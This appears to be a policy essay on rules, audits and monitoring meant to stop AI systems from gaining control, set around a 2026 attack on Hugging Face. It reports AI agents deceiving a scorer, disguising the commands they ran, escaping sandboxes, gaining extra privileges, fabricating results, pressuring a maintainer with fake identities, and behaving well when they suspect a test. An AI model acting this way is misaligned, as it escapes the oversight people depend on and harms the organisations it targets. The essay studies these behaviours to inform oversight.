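The possibility that AIs would voluntarily return decisions to people also does little to answer the third premise. Misaligned AIs would have no reason to do this, and after a trust handoff people would have no way to make them. Even if the AIs did return decisions, they could still be powerful enough to take them back. An ordinary shutdown also becomes harder once people have lost competence, because a ministry that can't write a budget without its AI will be slow to switch it off.

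### Why early systems may be easy to stop

In the optimistic case, the first AIs to cause serious trouble will be unreliable, easy to notice and easy to contain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly fit this description. They sometimes came into conflict over shared equipment, and METR found that they openly described their plans to deceive the scorer in their written reasoning. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, so the attack faded when many of their runs ended.

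Ordinary human caution has also worked. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the maintainer recognised the attempt and refused.

Failures like these also give people practice. The attack spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, developers may learn from many small failures before they face a large one. This makes it likely that people will stop the first few dangerous systems in time.

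It is less reassuring about later ones. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board by the end of June and let the test continue. They were also lucky that the target was Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the damage could have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more critical organisation with weaker security. Hugging Face uses AI to detect intruders, and many hospitals and banks may be less able to detect them.

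Future agents may be harder to spot. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research evaluated, agents made it look as though they were running one command while running another. They did this on a small scale to fool the automatic scorer, but the same trick could mislead a person reading the transcript.

A good record with one model may not carry over to the next, either. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up, so anyone who judged the sandbox by those models would have thought it secure.

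The optimistic case also mostly concerns accidents, where something visibly goes wrong and people want to stop the AI. But an AI that gains authority through drift may be reliable and popular, and the people who could switch it off may be the ones who depend on it most.

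## Rules on when a powerful AI may be run

Refusing an AI a job is easier than taking the job away once people depend on it, so rules about when an AI may start work could matter more than any plan for switching it off. The fourth premise is that present rules and monitoring do not reliably stop an AI from settling part of the future without a proper decision. Whether a rule helps depends on what triggers it, whether it covers training, testing and internal use, who can say no, and what happens to a company that breaks it. For example, a rule triggered only when a company releases a model would have missed roughly 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

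### What companies promise

Frontier developers wrote the first rules of this kind for themselves. Their *safety frameworks* list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems, and describe the safeguards the company must have before it continues. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of three early frameworks, found conditions for halting both development and deployment if the safeguards fell short. The frameworks also provided for tests during training and both before and after deployment, so as written they cover more than most laws do.

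But the company also chooses which abilities count as dangerous, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework. It may have legitimate reasons to rewrite it, because nobody knew in 2023 which tests would matter in 2026. Still, a limit does little to constrain a company that can change it on the day it reaches it. The frameworks do have some effect. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity before releasing it, and slowed the release.

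The attack on Hugging Face began during one of the tests that a framework depends on. A good framework would therefore also set conditions for running the tests. OpenAI was already using a sandbox, so the conditions would have to be stricter than requiring one.

In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as an alternative to regulation (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Deadlines followed in December: 31 December for hiring outside auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire 2026, *Trump AI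 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

The government has informal power as well. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes an executive order that set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. Shakeel Hashim, who writes about AI policy, thinks the Trump administration's current approach is close to a licensing system for releases. An informal veto may well stop a dangerous model, but outsiders can't check the reasons for using it, and an administration could also use it to help a friendly company.

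### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and makes them legally accountable for following it. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a company must publish a report on a new model before deploying it.

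SB 53 also covers internal use, though less openly. Before a company uses a frontier model extensively in-house, its framework must explain its safeguards and why it believes they are adequate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The company must consider the risk that the model will get around the people and systems overseeing it. Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks from internal use.

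New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is nearly identical to California's law on these points. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws clause by clause in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) and found a few differences. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large developers to register with the state, which California doesn't, but it lacks California's protections for employees who report dangers. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

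It is less clear whether the European Union's AI Act covers AI used only inside the company that developed it. The Act applies when a company places a general-purpose model on the market or puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". A model that never leaves the company and isn't part of a larger system might not be covered. But under an introductory clause of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that connecting a model to tools for staff in the EU would usually be enough for the Act to apply, though nobody has tested this reading in court. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

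| | Trigger | Training, testing and internal use | Who can say no? | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Abilities the company chooses | All three, if the company includes them | The company | Bad publicity, and a possible fine in California |
| SB 53 | Release, or "extensive" internal use | Internal use, but little on training and testing | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
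| RAISE Act | As SB 53, plus registration | As SB 53 | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code | Placing on the market or putting into service | The model's whole life, if the Act covers it | The company, though the European Commission can later order a model's withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In every row, the company makes the initial decision. The state laws can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but they can't make it adopt a stricter one. The punishment is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers take in far more. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

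Reporting duties would not have made much difference in July. OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents on 20 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have run out on 23 July, ten days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. California's deadline would have been 4 August, if its law required OpenAI to report at all. The Assembly's analysis records that lawmakers narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. An agent that escapes and injures nobody may therefore not qualify, although regulators would most like to hear about that case early.

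### Three ways to slip through

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how these laws treat internal deployment. They find the same gaps in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill sponsored by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal.

*Scope ambiguity* means that it is unclear whether a rule applies to a system. Both state laws cover "extensive" internal use, but neither defines "extensive". It might depend on how many people use the model, for how long, or how much the company relies on the results. This ambiguity could have left the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face uncovered. Few people at OpenAI used it, so the company could have said in good faith that it wasn't in extensive use, even while hundreds of agents were running on it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a larger gap. It forbids developers to deploy a model without complying with a federal evaluation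 programme, but defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could use a model to design its successors for years without triggering the ban.

A broad definition could slow down safety research. Researchers who study how models deceive people have to run models that deceive people, and they would learn less if they had to wait three months for a permit each time. The EU Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, but not a model that speeds up commercial development. That seems the right place to draw the line, though an AI company can describe a lot of its work as research.

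*Static compliance* means assessing a system at fixed points while it keeps changing. Suppose a company assesses a coding agent in January and improves it by 3% a week. Its rules require a new assessment after any change of more than 10%. No weekly change is large enough to require one, so the company complies with its rules even though the agent is 47% better than the assessed version after a quarter and more than four and a half times as good after a year. Under both state laws, the developer decides which modifications are substantial enough to require disclosure. The EU's Code is somewhat better because it names events such as giving a model more tools, but the developer still judges whether the change undermines its earlier safety argument.

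The company could narrow this gap fairly easily by measuring each change against the last version it fully assessed rather than against last week's version. In the example, the agent would then pass the 10% mark in the fourth week. Companies may object to the cost, and a full assessment every month would be expensive for an agent that only tidies code. They could instead run cheap automated tests every week and do a full assessment only when the tests find a large change or the agent gains a dangerous permission.

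*Information asymmetry* means that regulators don't know what to ask about. When a company sells a model, customers complain, journalists test it and competitors take it apart, but none of this happens with a model used only internally. A trading firm, for example, might train a very capable model to manage its own money and never sell access to it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy request the model's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know that the firm had it. New York's register would identify the firm if it signed up, but the register doesn't list developers' internal systems or describe what they can do.

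*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same complaint. The institute favours much stricter rules, and its analysis would have developers disclose what they are doing before training or internal use begins. Other industries accept far more oversight. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies submit their plans before they test on people.

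The usual objection is that secrets leak. A government office that held the weights of every frontier model would be one of the best targets for theft in the world. This is a good reason not to send it the weights, but a weaker reason not to tell it that a model exists, what the model can do and what it has permission to change. Evaluators can also work on the company's premises, so the weights don't have to leave.

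### Deciding before internal use

In 2025, when hardly any rule dealt with internal deployment, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research drafted a set of their own. They had examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most could be read to cover internal use, if a regulator chose to read them that way. They also looked at industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where oversight begins in the laboratory rather than at the point of sale. They made five recommendations to AI companies:

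- Extend safety frameworks to internal deployment, and test a model for scheming before staff start using it.
- Decide who may use the most advanced internal systems, and for what, with more access only for those who need it.
- Set up a team to supervise internal deployment, and a board to oversee the decisions.
- Give selected staff and government agencies a description of each system, its abilities and its safeguards before internal use.
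- Draw up emergency plans with governments.

No measure has to be perfect, because each should catch some of what the others miss. The recommendation on oversight is the most relevant to OpenAI's failure in July, because the warnings had reached different people. A team whose whole job was to supervise internal systems might have connected the warnings before anyone restarted the tests.

It might also have approved the restart. An internal board's members work for the company, and they know what a month's delay would cost it. Stix and colleagues addressed companies to keep their proposals narrow, not because they thought companies were the best place to intervene. They suggest that a government could offer help with energy and security in exchange for information about internal systems. That would make openness more attractive, but it would give the companies considerable influence over how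 much they reveal.

SB 53 has turned part of the Apollo plan into law by requiring frameworks to cover internal use and giving the state its quarterly summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It lets companies design their own precautions and gives government bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims.

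Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but say much work remains. California needs better ways to evaluate models, and it has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also needs to plan for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Even basic matters, such as which companies the law should apply to and how detailed their frameworks must be, still depend on how the state implements it.

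So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on checking what they report. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected from the start that the law had no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper add that companies send summaries rather than the underlying test results. An official who reads that a company considers its internal risks low learns only the company's stated opinion, which is useful mainly if it later emerges that the company knew the risks were higher.

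### The three bills in Congress

A company that ignored these recommendations would not break any federal law. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals to change that. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

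| | Approval beforehand | Who tests the models? | Limits on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not generally required | Independent organisations | Not directly addressed |
| MONITOR Act | Required before release | Independent organisations | Not directly addressed |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Tests before internal or external deployment, with a government power to block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could require them |

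The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill to replace a "patchwork" of state rules with national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter about release, but a licensing rule that covers only release still lets a company use an unlicensed model for its own research, where the most powerful models are already in use.

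The SAFE AI Act draft goes further on every point in the table. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue the developer. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow or what goes into developing them. The Center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

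Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among the proposal's sponsors, says in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. This delay is a problem because the length of task that the best agents can complete would grow about 23-fold in that time if it kept doubling every four months.

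Regulators may also lack the tools they would need. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in a framework OpenAI had proposed, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The objection applies equally to the bills, because an official who has to approve or refuse a model needs a test whose result would justify refusing. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* accepts that standards for automated AI research seem important but doubts that policymakers could yet design good ones. It appeared in Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI.

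The immaturity of AI tests is a serious problem for detailed standards. It is less serious for simple rules, because checking whether an agent can change the system that monitors it doesn't require a new science of evaluation. It is also an odd reason to let companies proceed, since they would be relying on the same tests. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition drew the opposite conclusion from the summer's incidents and called for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

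Anthropic's draft bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A high threshold protects companies from officials who block models arbitrarily, but requiring an "imminent" risk would exclude nearly everything that happens slowly, including a company handing its research to an AI one task at a time.

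Federal law could also weaken the existing rules. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed it without a federal equivalent, it could remove the quarterly summaries, which are among the few American requirements that deal with internal use.

### Calls to slow down together

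*Pacing* AI development means keeping it from advancing faster than the work of making it safe. By the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly asking for this, and some of their employees wanted training to stop. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in December that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, Newsweek reports.

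Companies have a reason to ask for a common rule instead of slowing down on their own. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and halves its speed for safety. If the rival carries on as before, it catches up in six months, and from then on the less careful company sets the pace. If a law halves the speed of both, the careful company keeps its lead and both have twice as long to find their mistakes.

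The same reasoning makes the calls weak evidence of sincerity, because a chief executive can ask for a rule he doesn't expect to get and race in the meantime. Support for a particular law that would bind the company is better evidence. Anthropic's draft bill is discouraging by that standard, though the company told Politico that the draft represented proposals it had been making openly since June.

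On 7 December, California senators introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The SAFE AI Act draft would allow limits on inputs as well as abilities. Limiting inputs is sensible because an inspector can count chips more easily than measure a model's abilities. But better methods let a company do more with the same chips, so a limit on inputs would need regular tightening.

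The strongest objection to limiting the pace of AI development in only one country is that it gives other countries an advantage. American limits would restrict American companies while Chinese companies continued, and a developer might move some of its work abroad. An international agreement could apply the same limit to both countries and give each a way to check the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill therefore treats verifiable international agreements as the most likely way to succeed.

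Inspecting data centres, as Plan A proposes, would reveal much less about internal use than about large training runs. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre contained the declared number of chips without learning whether an agent running on them was allowed to rewrite its own monitor. Negotiators would also have to agree on what to limit, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that countries, and even US states, still disagree on key definitions and on what their rules should cover. An agreement could therefore remove much of the pressure to hurry and still leave each country to find out how its own companies use their models.

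### Which rules catch which route

The legal half of the fourth premise is true as of December 2026. California, New York and the EU do not require a company to get outside approval before running a powerful model internally. The bills would improve on this, but unevenly, because accidents, drift and ill-considered choices call for different rules.

Requiring approval does little to prevent accidents, because developers don't plan them and so can't seek approval for them. OpenAI could have lost control of its agents in July even if it had held a licence for every product it sold. Rules to prevent accidents have to apply during training and testing, and cover whether the sandbox has a route to the internet, who is watching the run, and who can stop it. OpenAI's proposal that developers submit a safety case before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run would apply early enough, but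 someone outside the company would need the power to reject the safety case. Liability would also help, because it gives companies a reason to look for mistakes that regulators haven't thought of. Incident reports mainly help other companies avoid similar accidents.

Drift is the hardest to catch by law because there is no single moment when a rule obviously applies. California's quarterly summaries come closest to catching it, but they would be much more useful if they had to list everything an internal AI can read, change and set in motion, so that officials could compare the lists over time. A law could also make permissions expire. If an agent's authority to alter training code lapsed every six months, someone would have to renew it by name, and could reasonably ask what else the agent had acquired in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act draft's power to require human oversight might achieve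 the same result in AI research, but it would not help with a hospital or a ministry that let an ordinary commercial model take over its decisions.

Prior approval is best suited to preventing ill-considered choices, because one person proposes the action and another can refuse it. A board that had to justify to government evaluators its decision to put an AI in charge of its research would at least have to write down its reasons. The MONITOR Act would require such a review only before release, while the draft SAFE AI Act would also involve evaluators before internal use.

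Neither arrangement protects much when the government itself is in a hurry to use an AI. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model, but the president can fire the Secretary, who is unlikely to refuse if the president wants an AI to run air defence or decide who gets a visa. A rule for that case would have to bind the government too, for instance by requiring a vote of Congress before an AI takes over a power that the law gives to an official.

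## Monitoring AI systems while they run

A rule that an agent's permissions must expire, or that a named person must be able to stop it, helps only if someone knows the agent is running. The other half of the fourth premise is that current monitoring doesn't give people enough information about running AI systems to reliably stop a dangerous one.

An organisation needs to know five things about every agent it runs: which model it uses; what it can read, change and trigger; whom it works for; how much computing power it uses; and who is allowed to stop it. A small firm could record all this on one page. A frontier developer may have tens of thousands of agents running at once, so its records can be out of date within a day.

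Both leading developers had gaps of this kind in 2026. When OpenAI was shutting down the model after the attack on Hugging Face, it overlooked one version. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

Computing power is probably the easiest of the five to measure. An agent that tidies files doesn't need 500 chips, so a sudden rise in use is worth investigating even if nobody understands what the agent is doing. Low use is less reassuring, because a harmful action such as changing a password can take almost no computing power.

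### Auditing companies as well as models

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses a model.

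Monitoring should also cover the whole company because a model's access and oversight can drift over time. Suppose evaluators test a model in January and find that it could do little harm with the access it has. By June, one team has let it read the company's passwords, another has let it install software, and a third has stopped reviewing the changes it makes. The same model would get the same score on a new ability test, but the January conclusion no longer holds.

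*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against the "abstraction error" of judging one part of a company as if it were the whole. It recommends that auditors examine AI systems, hardware and management together, with access to staff, records of decisions and figures on computing power. It also recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they stop being true. For instance, a finding that an agent can't reach the internet would lapse once someone connected it.

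They also describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing so far to a review of the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies which private information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

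METR wanted to know whether internal agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- *Means* covers what harmful things the agents were able to do.
- *Motive* covers whether they might try.
- *Opportunity* covers whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that agents plausibly met all three conditions for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. Because all three are necessary, a company could have prevented a rogue deployment by removing the opportunity, for example with tighter permissions or better monitoring. METR's conclusion implies that the safeguards of early 2026 might not have been enough to prevent a small rogue deployment.

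The evidence on motive includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents escaped sandboxes, gained extra privileges, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. These cases show that such behaviour happens at several developers, but its frequency is unknown because nobody has counted the comparable runs in which agents behaved well.

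In a May report, METR said it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. The attack on Hugging Face two months later was close to a small rogue deployment, although OpenAI itself had started the agents' runs. The attack faded when many of those runs ended, which fits METR's view that agents couldn't yet make such a deployment last.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could influence it in other ways. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and each could remove private information about itself. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. One reader commented that an evaluator depends more on this relationship than a company does on being evaluated.

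These pressures would all tend to make the report milder, so its warning about small rogue deployments is easier to trust than its reassurance about large ones.

### How low was the risk at Anthropic?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It based this partly on the grounds that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

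METR reviewed the argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

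A model's limited capability is a poor long-term safeguard, because the company is working to make its models more capable. If a model is safe only because it can't hide what it does, the company will need a new argument that the next model is safe, whereas good monitoring might protect against both models.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

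METR separately examined the danger that AI would speed up AI research too much in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if the company recognises it at the time. METR published this view in November, nearly four months after mid-July.

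### What monitors can and can't catch

Companies rely on monitors day to day because they can't wait for an outside review. These monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that read what agents do and write. Some block an action before it takes effect. Others check the records later, which interferes less with people's work but catches problems only after they happen.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large a task monitoring is. After a first scan for break-ins by its own models missed one, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

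People couldn't have read that many, so Anthropic had little choice but to use Claude to check Claude. The result is reassuring, especially because Claude found all four cases that people already knew about. But all four were of one kind, and the search could still have missed kinds of harm nobody had thought to describe.

Since the July break-in, OpenAI has improved its monitors, and staff now have 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert before they must pause the activity. METR has also helped OpenAI stress-test a monitor, and the two have provisionally agreed on another assessment, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outside testing matters because a month without alarms could mean either that the agents are behaving well or that the monitor isn't working.

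### When models suspect a test

Monitors and tests both become less informative if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model able to recognise tests might appear harmless in all of them and behave differently afterwards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

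A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a test would expose a misaligned model 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test would expose it only 3.2% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 9.7%.

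A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave the same way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, and that the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

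Monitoring a model during real work avoids part of the problem. If the model wrongly suspects that real work is a test, it will presumably behave well, so its suspicion does no harm until it learns to tell the two apart. Developers could make this harder to learn by using real tasks as tests. But real work offers few chances to do something terrible, and a company can't safely create more of them to test the model.

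### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluator can ask why a monitor was off on a particular day, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model.

Anthropic gave six METR staff "employee-like" access in October 2026 and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

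Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove much of the evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a good reason, given the danger of a race, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR for much of its argument. METR was at least free to say that evidence had been redacted and to describe in general terms what was missing.

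OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. Apollo and Transluce have published detailed terms:

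| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other private information |
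| Other limits | No company veto | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, or Apollo must establish it independently | Nothing published about internal-only models |

The last restriction on Transluce is the most worrying for internal deployment. Under these terms, a public report on the Hugging Face attack would have had to leave out nearly all the agents involved, because they ran on an internal-only model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will know more than the public, but people outside OpenAI's governance may not learn what it was told.

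*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles OpenAI proposed for outside assessors was time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole, but less sense when the finding is that an agent has too much authority, since publishing that doesn't help anyone exploit it.

The access has been disappointing so far. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily deter someone who wants to report a problem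 with their manager's project. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence it while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

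Chen may be right that OpenAI always planned to start small. But Apollo had set out to check four claims, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says every developer should be able to make before continuing:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
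4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo could learn something about the first claim from one part of one model's training, but almost nothing about the third. Nightingale's researchers think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, the most useful part of Apollo's report may be its account of what it couldn't examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that account as an essential part of the agreement.

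### Letting outsiders see a handoff

Six evaluators can't watch everything, and most people will never see their findings, so companies could also disclose more themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company might publish how long a task its best internal model can finish, what share of its agents can change code without approval, how much of the agents' activity it monitors, and who can stop them.

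Disclosing details of a monitor could help someone avoid it, and disclosing details of a model's abilities could encourage a rival to hurry. The paper therefore considers both public documents and private reports to regulators. The number of agents with a given permission seems safe to publish, but an exact description of how a monitor works should probably stay private.

A government that wanted to know whether a company was handing control to its AIs would need more specific figures. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying, among other things, whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. This is nearly the definition of a trust handoff, so if each frontier developer answered the question every year, a government could see how close each one was to that point. To track a decision handoff, officials could ask how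 often people reject what an AI proposes, and whether those people could still do the work without it. The rejection rate is hard to interpret alone, because it could fall simply because people had stopped reading the proposals.

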